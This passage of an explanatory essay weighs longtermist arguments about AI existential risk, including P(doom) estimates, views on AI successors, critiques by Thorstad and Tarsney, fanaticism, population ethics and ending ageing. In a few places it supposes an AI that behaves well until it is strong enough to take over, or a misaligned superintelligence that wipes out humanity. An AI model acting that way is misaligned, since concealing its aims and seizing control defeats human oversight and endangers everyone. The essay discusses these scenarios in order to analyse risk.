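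MacAskill illustrates this with *S* = 80% and *F* = 10%, which he says are close to his own views. Making survival certain would raise the product from 8% to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why *F* might be so low by imagining a "common-sense utopia". Its hundred billion people are very happy and can do almost anything that harms nobody, while Earth is a natural paradise. It could still have a serious flaw. Its citizens might stay in one solar system, although a galaxy full of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times more. They might own digital minds and treat them much worse than they should. Or they might fill space with machines in a state of bliss, which would lose nearly all the future's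 potential value if a good life also requires friendship and knowledge. But if only experience matters, choosing friendship and knowledge over bliss would be wasteful. Slave-owning societies often failed to notice what was wrong with them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that ours is making a similar mistake with the tens of billions of farm animals that suffer each year.

They use a toy model to show how one flaw could matter so much. In the model, the future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average future is worth only 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. Half of all futures are worth less than 0.01, and about one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48.

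The result depends on multiplying the factors and treating them as independent. If the value were their average instead, a typical future would score about 0.5. The factors may also be linked, since a civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other things right. If all five rose and fell together, the average value would be 1/6, more than five times the result for independent factors. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply on the EA Forum, objects that the factors never go below zero, although a future could contain enough suffering to be worse than nothing. It also points out that with hundreds of factors the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. Improving the future would then matter more than ensuring survival, even if improving it were extremely difficult. Nobody knows how to count the factors, and the answer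 changes so much with their number that it is a poor guide to priorities.

The low value of *F* also implies something that many people will reject. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a future has half the value of the best one if it is as good as a coin toss between the best one and extinction. If the common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best future, then a coin toss that might kill everyone is a better prospect than a guarantee of that utopia. They concede that their view is not intuitively obvious, and add that taking a gamble might be wrong even if its prospects are better. Moorhouse says in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future with a tiny fraction of the best one's value need not be barren or hollow. It might be like our own world without the harm and pain.

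MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that this work may be hard to make progress on. Preventing a catastrophe is a fairly definite task, but it is unclear what anyone can do now to make a civilisation wiser thousands of years from now. He suggests reducing the risk that a few people take power, giving AI systems good and reflective values, and deciding carefully what rights digital minds should have. Because he is unsure how much such work can achieve, he claims only that it is roughly as important as work on survival.

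### Dangers that aligned AI could remove

AI could also protect people. A system that designed a vaccine within days of an outbreak might stop an engineered pandemic, and one that could verify disarmament might make war less likely. Bostrom argued in 2003 that the order of inventions matters for this reason. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help manage advanced nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it without that help and then survive superintelligence too.

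*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) cites forecasts made by AI systems for the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO). These put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, and the chance that AI will kill something like a billion people by then at under 5%. If the two figures refer to disasters of similar size, nuclear war, disease and other causes account for more than 3.5 percentage points. Aligned AI could remove only part of that risk, and only if it arrived in time.

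The protection also depends on whom the AI obeys. According to Gulf News, Anthropic says it blocked a request for help with a proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful, although such research could also lead to better vaccines. A system that did whatever any user asked would help attackers as well as defenders. Similarly, an AI strong enough to enforce worldwide peace could also enforce a dictatorship.

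### What the probability estimates mean

P(doom) is the probability someone assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term became widely known in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed that the danger was real and estimated its probability. Older estimates appear in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), and Smith reproduces a chart from a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The survey figure below is Smith's reading of that chart.

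| Who | When | Outcome | Estimate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 published AI researchers | 2023 | Human extinction or similar | About a third said 10% or more | Smith |
| 89 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), alongside other experts | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | The Irish Times |
| Nine expert forecasters | 2023 | AI kills most of humanity by 2200 | 30.5% | The Irish Times |
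| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Hindustan Times |
| AIRO's AI forecasters | 2026 | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | Under 5% | Harford |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% | Hindustan Times |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% | Irving |

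The highest estimate is more than a hundred times the lowest, but the estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Amodei's phrase could include outcomes that everyone survives, and the disaster in AIRO's estimate would leave most people alive. The deadlines differ by more than 150 years and can be misreported. The Irish Times gave 2030 as the deadline for Hubinger's figure, although he wrote about the next decade.

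Small disagreements also grow over a long argument. Suppose extinction requires five steps. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, would put the chance of extinction at 59%, while someone who gives each step 50% would put it at 3%. For most of the steps, there is little evidence to show whose estimates are better.

Irving says he is not claiming precision. He used to give a range of 10% to 90%, but eventually decided that the honest course was to state the middle of it, according to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language news report. His 50% therefore expresses how little he thinks anyone knows, not a finding that the danger is five times Hubinger's minimum. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further and writes that predictions vary so much "because we are clueless". She still thinks the superforecasters are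 probably closer to the truth, but if everyone is clueless, their estimate of 0.38% is as doubtful as Irving's 50%.

Forecasters normally earn trust by predicting a precise outcome by a deadline, then waiting to see who was right. Harford observes that this test is unsatisfactory when the outcome is everyone's death. AIRO partly avoids the problem by also forecasting smaller AI disasters that people can observe, such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. A good record on those forecasts would be useful evidence about accidents and misuse, but much weaker evidence about a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over.

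In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that AI companies have set the terms of debate, and that the public assumes the people making a technology must know best. His complaint is a good reason not to treat insiders' estimates as measurements. Hubinger knows a great deal about how AI models behave, but the chance of extinction also depends on biosecurity, military command and politics. Insiders also disagree with each other. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water".

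But the danger could still be real despite the industry's influence, and the industry did not invent the idea. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that the concern goes back decades, long before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

How much the disagreement matters depends on whose lives count. If a billion years of later generations count, even a 0.38% risk would justify a decade's delay that reduces it slightly. If only people alive today count, a rough calculation suggests the delay would have to cut the risk by nearly eight percentage points, which is impossible if the whole risk is 0.38% but might be achievable if it is 50%. Smaller efforts can be justified by a much smaller reduction in risk. Gowers, who remains undecided about the danger, has joined the advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He notes that cutting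 the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average.

### Would flourishing AI successors make up for human extinction?

All of these estimates concern the deaths of humans. Whether those deaths would also mean the loss of the long-run future depends on what came next. Greaves argued that a takeover by intelligent, sentient AI need not be an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly count the end of the human population as extinction only if no "morally valuable successor" replaces it.

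Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher and Turing Award winner, is willing to accept such a replacement. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* quotes him from an essay by David Price in the *Wall Street Journal*. Sutton compares making AI to having a child, and asks whether parents would want a button that could turn the child off. He sees nothing "sacred" about human beings, and points out that most species go extinct. If humans were preventing the universe from being as good as it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella says the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity.

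Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers this kind of thinking dangerous in itself. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies picture a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. There is little evidence that many people at these companies think this way. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who knows the industry well, told Price that only a small number do, but that they hold influential positions.

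Hendrycks's article drew several objections in an EA Forum discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One commenter objects that he rejects impartial utilitarianism because he dislikes its conclusions, and that slave owners could have rejected it for the same reason. The commenter adds that a utilitarian may want humans to stay in control, because AIs might feel nothing or might suffer. Another participant argues that anyone who wants flourishing successors still has to solve alignment, since a misaligned superintelligence would pursue some arbitrary goal rather than its own or anyone else's wellbeing. A third replies that a system that aimed to maximise its own wellbeing might succeed and wipe out humans in the process. Even then, somebody would have had to give the system the right goal, so hoping for worthy successors doesn't justify carelessness.

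AIs also don't need humanity to disappear in order to flourish. Ord puts the number of galaxies in the affectable universe, the part we could ever influence, at about 20 billion. Leaving the whole Milky Way to humans would reduce the AIs' potential by roughly one part in 20 billion, so an impartial utilitarian would gain almost nothing by replacing people.

The same arithmetic supports Hendrycks's fear. If human survival is worth only one part in 20 billion, a strict utilitarian who felt sure that the AIs would flourish should sacrifice every human being for any improvement in the AIs' prospects larger than that. Someone who takes the person-affecting view would refuse, because eight billion people would die and the AIs who benefited would not otherwise have existed. Many people who value future lives would also refuse, because they think it wrong to kill people to make room for happier ones.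 Sutton's comparison with children does not meet this objection, because parents who expect their children to outlive them do not expect to be killed by them, and having a child does not put everyone else's life at risk.

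## Does the argument from the size of the future hold up?

A person can refuse to sacrifice anyone and still think that the long-run future should come first when governments spend money or graduates choose careers. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) makes this view precise. It claims that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future starts, say, a hundred years from now, and "good" means expected good, given what people know when they decide.

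### The premises and the prices

The argument rests on four premises:

- The expected number of future beings is vast. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴.
- People can do something now that changes how the far future goes, and the change will last.
- The value of an outcome is the total welfare in it, and a benefit counts the same whenever it occurs.
- When the outcome is uncertain, the value of an option is its expected value.

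Greaves and MacAskill support the claim that changes can last by looking for conditions that tend to persist once the world is in them. Extinction is the clearest case, since humans are very unlikely to evolve again. Rule by a superintelligence with fixed goals may be another such condition. If someone shifts the odds between two such conditions before the world settles into either, the effect lasts as long as the condition does.

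They then compare how much good $100 does. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The other rows give the expected number of lives, or the equivalent in value, that $100 would add, depending on how many lives are to come.

| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
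| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The right-hand column assumes that humanity never settles space or creates digital minds. On that assumption, only AI safety beats bednets, and its row has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill concede that there are no hard data on what AI safety work achieves. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They were writing in 2021, when they knew of only one major foundation focused on the problem. They are unsure whether the argument would hold if the world already spent a great deal on the long-run future.

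The AI estimate could be 4,000 times too high and still match bednets in the right-hand column. This large margin allows for disappointing results, but not for work that is as likely to do harm as good. Stephen Casper, for example, fears that alignment research will help a few people seize power. Greaves and MacAskill point out that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, because it would not have occurred to them to hasten the scientific revolution. People today may be missing something just as important.

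Greaves and MacAskill reply that ignorance alone doesn't favour bednets, because someone who doesn't know which projects help can pay for research to find out, or invest the money until a better opportunity appears. They think it is too pessimistic to say that AI safety work is at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. They are probably right about the field as a whole, but a donor has to choose a particular project, and the odds for that project may be much less clear.

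### Why high risk can make safety less valuable

People who prioritise reducing existential risk often think the risk is very high. Ord puts it at one in six this century. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that such pessimism undermines their case, because a species in that much danger probably has little future left to save. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully and that people should maximise expected value, and disputes only how long humanity should expect to last.

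Suppose that each century humanity survives has value v, and that the probability of extinction is r in every century. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4 times v. Someone now reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone, so the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival brings the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones, which is v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The gain is therefore

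f × r × v/r = f × v.

Cutting the 20% risk in half, for example, raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. Survival is worth 5v, so the value of the future rises from 4v to 4.5v, a gain of 0.5v. Halving a 2% risk would also gain 0.5v, because the lower risk makes the future ten times as long but the cut adds only a tenth as much to the chance of survival. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value.

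If the risk is a constant 20% per century and each century has ten billion lives, the expected number of future lives is 40 billion, compared with Greaves and MacAskill's 10²⁴. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving a hundred centuries is about one in five billion. Calculations that multiply a small cut in this century's risk by an enormous number of future lives assume that humanity will usually survive the later centuries too. According to a forum *Summary* of another of Thorstad's papers, he thinks the leading models overstate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude.

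Safety work can still have value under Thorstad's result. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, spending $1 billion on AI safety cuts this century's risk by 0.001 percentage points. If survival is worth five centuries of ten billion lives each, that saves the equivalent of 500,000 lives, about twice as many as the same money would save through bednets. Safety work could therefore still be the better use of the money, but by a factor of two instead of trillions. Thorstad allows that some of it may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today.

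He also tests more generous assumptions. Later centuries may be worth more than this one, for instance because humanity spreads through space and its territory grows with the cube of time. Reducing this century's 20% risk by a tenth would then gain 60.5v instead of 0.1v. But if the risk were 0.2% per century, the same proportional cut would gain about 75 million v, so with growth, the value of a cut depends even more on the risk being low. Without growth, reducing a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century gains only 0.56v.

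### What if the danger is temporary?

The best reply to Thorstad is that the risk will not stay at 20%. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. If humanity survives this period, the risk may fall very low and stay there.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one. Humanity gets the benefit of the safe period only if it also survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries. Thorstad finds that reducing this century's risk by a fraction f gains

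f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V,

where V is the expected value of the safe period once humanity reaches it. The first term can never exceed v, so any enormous gain must come from the second. The table applies his formula to halving a 20% risk this century.

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
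| 1% | 8v | 1.8v | 0.5v |
| 0.1% | 80v | 14v | 0.5v |
| 0.01% | 800v | 135v | 0.5v |
| One in a million | 80,000v | 13,400v | 2.3v |

The reply restores very large stakes, but only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of dying. One will be safe after the weekend and should do everything possible to survive it. The other faces the same daily risk for a year and might as well enjoy the time that remains.

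He doubts the usual reasons for expecting safety. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how wisdom would reduce the risk by so much so quickly. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only about one in 10,000 per century. A few colonists on Mars probably wouldn't stop a hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth.

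The economic argument is stronger. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner models a society that, as it grows richer, gains less from each extra purchase and has more to lose, so it spends more and more on safety. Under certain conditions, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero. But he treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists most come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result assumes that society spends its resources optimally, but each country would prefer others to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

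Thorstad mentions AI as another possible route to safety but sets it aside as too complex for the paper. AI may be the most promising route. If much of today's risk comes from creating superintelligence, humanity might face that danger only once, and an aligned system could then guard against other dangers.

This restores the enormous stakes only if the system arrives within a century or two, remains aligned as people or AIs modify and replace it, and prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival. Bostrom has suggested that a single authority controlling civilisation could manage such risks. But a regime secure enough to prevent extinction for a million years may also be too secure for anyone to replace, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe as lock-in. Establishing such a regime could therefore make the future very long but deprive it of most of its value.

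The argument doesn't require confidence that AI will bring safety. Suppose someone sees only a 1% chance that the danger will last two centuries and then fall to one in a million per century. That possibility alone makes halving this century's risk worth about 800v. Thorstad's arguments make lasting safety look doubtful, but they don't justify near-certainty that it will never come.

### How quickly does influence fade?

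The effects of what people do today may fade even if humanity lasts. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney builds two models of how they fade. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health programmes, which would provide about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), or years of life weighted by how good they are. The other is reducing existential risk, which he assumes does no good until the year 3022.

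He deliberately makes the second option look weak. He supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, its chance of surviving those years would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

After 3022, various events could cancel the benefit. A later catastrophe might kill everyone anyway. Or, had humans died out, another intelligent species might later have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere, in which case human survival would no longer make the difference between a civilisation and none. If such events occur at a constant rate ρ per year, the chance that the benefit still exists after t years is e^(−ρt). This has the same effect as discounting future value at a rate of ρ, but here later lives matter just as much and are discounted only because actions today are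 less likely to affect them.

In one of Tarsney's models, humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion QALYs a year. Multiplying that by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives about 0.00012 QALYs a year, so the benefit must last more than 80 million years to match public health. That requires a cancelling rate below about one in 80 million per year, which is very demanding. In the other model, humanity spreads outward at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people per star. The value at stake then grows quickly enough for existential risk work to do more good than public health if the cancelling rate is below about one in 7,400 per year.

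That equals a little over 1% per century. Thorstad's pessimistic example has a constant risk of 20% per century, which is well above that rate, so public health work is more valuable if such risk continues after 3022. If the cancelling rate is one in 100,000 per year, existential risk work is over 30,000 times as valuable as public health work, and nearly all of the benefit comes within about a million years. Tarsney concludes that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions or trillions.

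His figure for what $1 million achieves is as important as the cancelling rate. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI implies that the same money would reduce risk by one in 100 million, half a million times his figure. If that reduction lasted until 3022, existential risk work could still be the better use of money even if humanity never left the Earth and the cancelling rate afterwards were as high as 0.6% a year, though nobody has measured either figure.

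Tarsney then allows for uncertainty. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of space settlement below one in 1,000. He thinks the same of the chance that, if settlement happens, the cancelling rate is one in a million per year or lower. Multiplied together, these minimum chances come to only one in a million, but that is enough to make existential risk work at least 47 times as valuable as public health. Adding a one in a million chance that settlers surround stars with computers running happy minds raises the figure to over 100 billion. One reviewer thought this last scenario might deserve a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney disagrees but admits the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

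### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Longtermism passes Tarsney's test, but perhaps only by relying on probabilities that most people would ignore. On his pessimistic figures, the scenarios that give it the advantage might have a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Some defenders don't see this as a problem. *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that a one in 10¹⁶ chance of 10⁵⁶ future people gives an expected 10⁴⁰ people.

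Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem with a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives on average, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it prefers such gambles however small the chance, as long as the prize is large enough.

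Ignoring very small probabilities is one way to avoid fanaticism, but the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every way of avoiding it has consequences that are hard to accept. A 99% chance of saving a million lives looks better than saving a thousand for certain. Reducing the probability by another hundredth of itself and multiplying the number of lives by a thousand again looks like a further improvement, and so does each repetition. After about 2,750 steps, the probability is one in a trillion. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, the last gamble is better than saving a thousand lives for certain.

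Anyone who rejects the last gamble must therefore reject at least one step, and hold that at that step even an arbitrarily large increase in the prize can't make up for a slight drop in the chance of winning it. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that imply this "timid". They also show that timid theories sometimes make the right choice depend on things it can't affect, such as how well beings in a remote part of the universe are doing. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, which would make it hard to rank options at all.

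So fanaticism and its alternatives both have implausible consequences. How much this matters depends on how much money is being spent. Greaves and MacAskill think $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. That is ten times the risk of death from cycling 35 miles, and wearing a helmet to reduce that risk is not usually considered fanatical. For a donor with $10,000, the corresponding chance is one in ten billion, and few ordinary decisions depend on probabilities that small. If the estimate is roughly right, a government can act on the argument without being fanatical, but an individual may have to decide whether to trust expected value at probabilities too small to judge by intuition.

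### Is it good to create happy people?

Many people think it is good to make people happy but neither good nor bad to create more happy people. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, they seem to do nothing wrong, because nobody misses out. This intuition supports the person-affecting view. The view's main attraction is that it ties morality to someone's interests, whereas the impersonal view seems to treat people as containers for welfare.

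The view faces what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a government uses up a natural resource, so that people live slightly better for a few decades and much worse two centuries later. The policy also changes which people are born, so after two centuries no one alive would have existed under a more careful policy. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off, but it seems clearly wrong.

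Climate policy has the same structure. Greaves and MacAskill note that most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and that any serious climate policy will change who those people are. A view that ignored them would give governments little reason to prevent the damage. Some philosophers therefore adopt a "wide" person-affecting view. They pair each person in one possible future with someone in another, who may be a different person, and compare how well the two fare.

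This avoids the problem, but it also means that much of the far future counts again. A misaligned AI or a dictator might rule as many beings as a good government would, and make their lives far worse. On the wide view, that is a vast loss. Greaves and MacAskill use this to argue that strong longtermism doesn't require anyone to value extra happy lives. But the argument now supports only work to improve a future that will be populated anyway, and not asteroid detection for the sake of people who would otherwise never exist.

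The idea that extra happy lives are neutral is also hard to state without contradiction. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a welfare of 50, or a child with a welfare of 80. If adding either child is exactly as good as adding none, then the two children are equally good options, although 80 is plainly better than 50. A defender can reply that adding a child is neither better nor worse than adding none, but not exactly equal either. But then a policy that adds happy people and makes someone already alive slightly worse off may also be neither better nor worse than doing nothing, even though the only person whose interests supposedly count has lost something.

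The impersonal view also has a problem. If only total welfare matters, a world of ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each is worse than a world of ten trillion people with a welfare of 0.2 each, whose lives are barely worth living. The first world's total is one trillion and the second's is two trillion. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, because a world of wonderful lives seems better than a world of lives barely worth living, however many there are.

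A person can reach the same conclusion without adding up welfare. Suppose we start with the ten billion people at 100 and add another ten billion at 1, without affecting the first group. This does not seem worse, since nobody is worse off and the newcomers have lives worth living. Now suppose everyone's welfare becomes 51. This seems better still, because the total, the average and the degree of equality have all risen. Together, these judgements imply that twenty billion people at 51 are better than ten billion at 100. Repeating the two steps leads towards a huge population with lives barely worth living.

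Someone who thinks extra lives are neutral can resist this by denying that the first step is harmless once the whole sequence is in view, which is one attraction of that position. Others judge populations by their average welfare, but then adding people at −50 to a world where everyone is in agony at −100 would count as an improvement. Others accept the Repugnant Conclusion and say that nobody can reliably imagine trillions of lives. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory can satisfy all the conditions on certain short lists, even though each condition looks hard to deny. Every position therefore has some unattractive implication, so the Repugnant Conclusion alone is not a decisive reason to stop valuing future people.

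### From the best outcome to a duty

Even if benefiting the far future would produce the best results, it does not follow that people must do it, since most moral traditions allow them to spend some time and money on their own lives and to give special weight to certain claims. Greaves and MacAskill argue that these permissions are overridden when the stakes are very high. People may normally live with their families and buy luxuries, for example, but a war can require them to give up both. They conclude that people ought to choose one of the best options if the stakes for the future are vast and the sacrifice is modest. They think serious prohibitions are much harder to override, and reject the idea that a good long-run result could justify atrocities.

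In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that high stakes make other moral considerations insignificant. He also uses the non-identity problem to question whether better outcomes for the far future create a duty. If a choice determines who will exist, nobody in the worse future can complain that they would otherwise have been better off. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the same reasoning would excuse governments from acting on climate change.

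Another objection is that small benefits to many people may not add up to outweigh a large loss to one. Many people think, for example, that no number of mild headaches could outweigh a death. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, spending $4,000 on AI safety instead of bednets would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about one in 25 billion. No future person gains more than that chance, while on average one child whom the bednets would have saved dies of malaria. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War also made only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, yet may have had a duty to fight. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen argues that they have not shown that theories limiting this kind of adding up are clearly mistaken,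 and advises longtermists to argue against those theories directly.

### Could the future be worse than nothing?

All the calculations that favour survival depend on future lives being good on the whole. If they are mostly bad, a larger future is worse. Suppose humanity survives and its future is either good or bad, with probability b of a bad future that is k times as bad as the good one is good. The expected value is positive only if b is less than 1/(1 + k). If the two futures are equally extreme, the good one has to be more likely than the bad one. If the bad one would be 99 times as extreme, a 1% chance of it is enough to cancel all the expected good.

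Several things could make the future bad. Farming already causes animals great suffering, mostly because the methods that cause it make food cheaper. If digital minds can suffer, a civilisation that could copy them could copy suffering ones as easily as happy ones, and might not notice or care. Rival powers might deliberately create suffering as a threat. Some philosophers give misery more weight than happiness. On the most extreme view, happy lives add no value, so a future with even one miserable life is worse than a future with no lives at all.

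The main reason for optimism is that people usually try to make their own lives better, and very few want suffering for its own sake. Greater wealth and knowledge help them succeed and could make harmful practices unnecessary, for example by letting people produce meat without animals. This suggests there will be more deliberate good than deliberate harm, but most farm animals suffer as a side effect of food production. Nobody can tell from history whether the good will outweigh the harm overall, because the minds that experience most of it may be unlike any that have lived so far.

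It may still be worth surviving to find out whether the future would be good. Future people will know more about happiness, suffering and digital minds than anyone does today. If they discover that their civilisation does more harm than good, they can change it or end it, whereas extinction can't be reversed. This argument depends on the people or machines in power at the time being willing to act on the discovery. A cruel dictator would have no interest in doing so, and neither would an AI that did not care about suffering.

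Greaves and MacAskill accept that reducing the risk of human extinction is not good if the future is bad in expectation. They point out that shaping AI could still be valuable, because a very large population of some kind may exist whether or not AI goes well. Preventing an AI or a dictator from filling space with suffering would be worth as much to a pessimist as to an optimist, and perhaps more. But a pessimist would have to judge each safety measure by the kind of future it made more likely, because a measure that prevented extinction but left humanity under a cruel regime could be worse than doing nothing.

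## Would much longer and healthier lives be good?

Someone who doubts that the far future will be good can still care about the second stake, the chance that people alive today will escape ageing and disease. This section assumes that the treatments work, since whether anyone could develop them is a separate question. Most people want to be healthy and few want to die soon, which is a reason to think the treatments would be valuable. But some philosophers think that a much longer life would be no better than a normal one, and others worry that it would be good for the person who lived it but bad for everyone else.

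### The dragon

Bostrom (2002) argues for ending ageing through a fairy tale, *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant*. A dragon rules the planet and demands ten thousand people to eat every evening, then a hundred thousand as it grows. The victims are always old, although old people in this world are as fit as the young. After centuries of failed attacks, everyone accepts the tribute as a fact of life. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims, and orators say that ending up in the dragon's stomach is part of being human. When scientists find a material that can pierce the dragon's scales, the king is too busy hunting tigers and rattlesnakes to deal with their petitions. He eventually holds a hearing, where a small boy who wants his grandmother back wins over the crowd. Twelve years later a missile kills the dragon, and the king regrets that they started so late.

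Bostrom says explicitly only that the dragon represents ageing, but his lessons make clear what most of the other figures represent. The railway and its officials stand for health care, which took up a seventh of the American economy when he wrote, the same share of the king's economy that the dragon takes up. The tigers and rattlesnakes are smaller dangers that get more attention. The king's moral adviser calls the finitude of life a blessing, in phrases that Bostrom took mostly word for word from real opponents of life extension such as the bioethicist Leon Kass. The boy can see without any theory that the dragon is bad because it eats people.

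The argument is that the people in the fable have compelling reasons to kill the dragon, and ageing resembles the dragon in every way that matters morally, so we have compelling reasons to end ageing. Critics can accept the first premise and reject the second. Killing the dragon lets the people it would have eaten carry on with their lives unchanged, but Kass and others think that a life without ageing would be a different kind of life, and perhaps a worse one.

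Even in the fable, the king doesn't always choose speed. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist says the missile is ready. Launching at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back four years and lead to about 146 million deaths, at 100,000 a day. The king orders another week of checks. On those figures, he is right if the checks cut the chance of a miss by at least half a percentage point. His people could try again after a miss, but not after extinction.

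### Longer, healthier, or something new

Transhumanists claim that longer lives would be good, that healthier lives would be good, and that it would be good to have capacities no human now has. A reader can accept or reject each claim separately.

Bostrom (2003) says in *Transhumanist Values* that seventy or eighty years are often too few for a scholar or a city planner to finish one major project. He suggests that if Beethoven had stayed healthy until today, he might have become bad-tempered and talked only about his youth, or he might have reached a maturity we cannot now imagine. Bostrom sees no point in extra years on a ventilator, and he wants medicine to treat ageing itself because people saved from one disease of old age soon get another. He notes that curing all heart disease and cancer would add only six or seven years to life expectancy.

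Lives could also become healthier without becoming longer. Few of the objections to life extension would apply to a drug that kept everyone fit until 85 and then let them die in their sleep.

The third claim goes furthest. Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is written in the voice of the reader's possible future self, who has read every library and feels a happiness beyond human words. This future self urges humans to make their lives secure, expand their minds and raise their capacity for joy. Bostrom argues for this in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) by imagining a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. The tribe could reasonably expect so large an area to hold something valuable. Likewise, more capable minds could live a far wider range of lives than we can, and some of those lives would probably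 be better than any human life.

The range of possible posthuman lives probably also includes some that are worse than ours, and Bostrom grants that some would be wretched. The size of the range is a reason to explore it carefully, as he recommends, but it doesn't show how often explorers would come to harm. No one with posthuman capacities has reported what they are like. The claim about longer life has better evidence, because researchers can ask ninety-year-olds whether they want to live another year.

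### What death takes from an eighty-year-old

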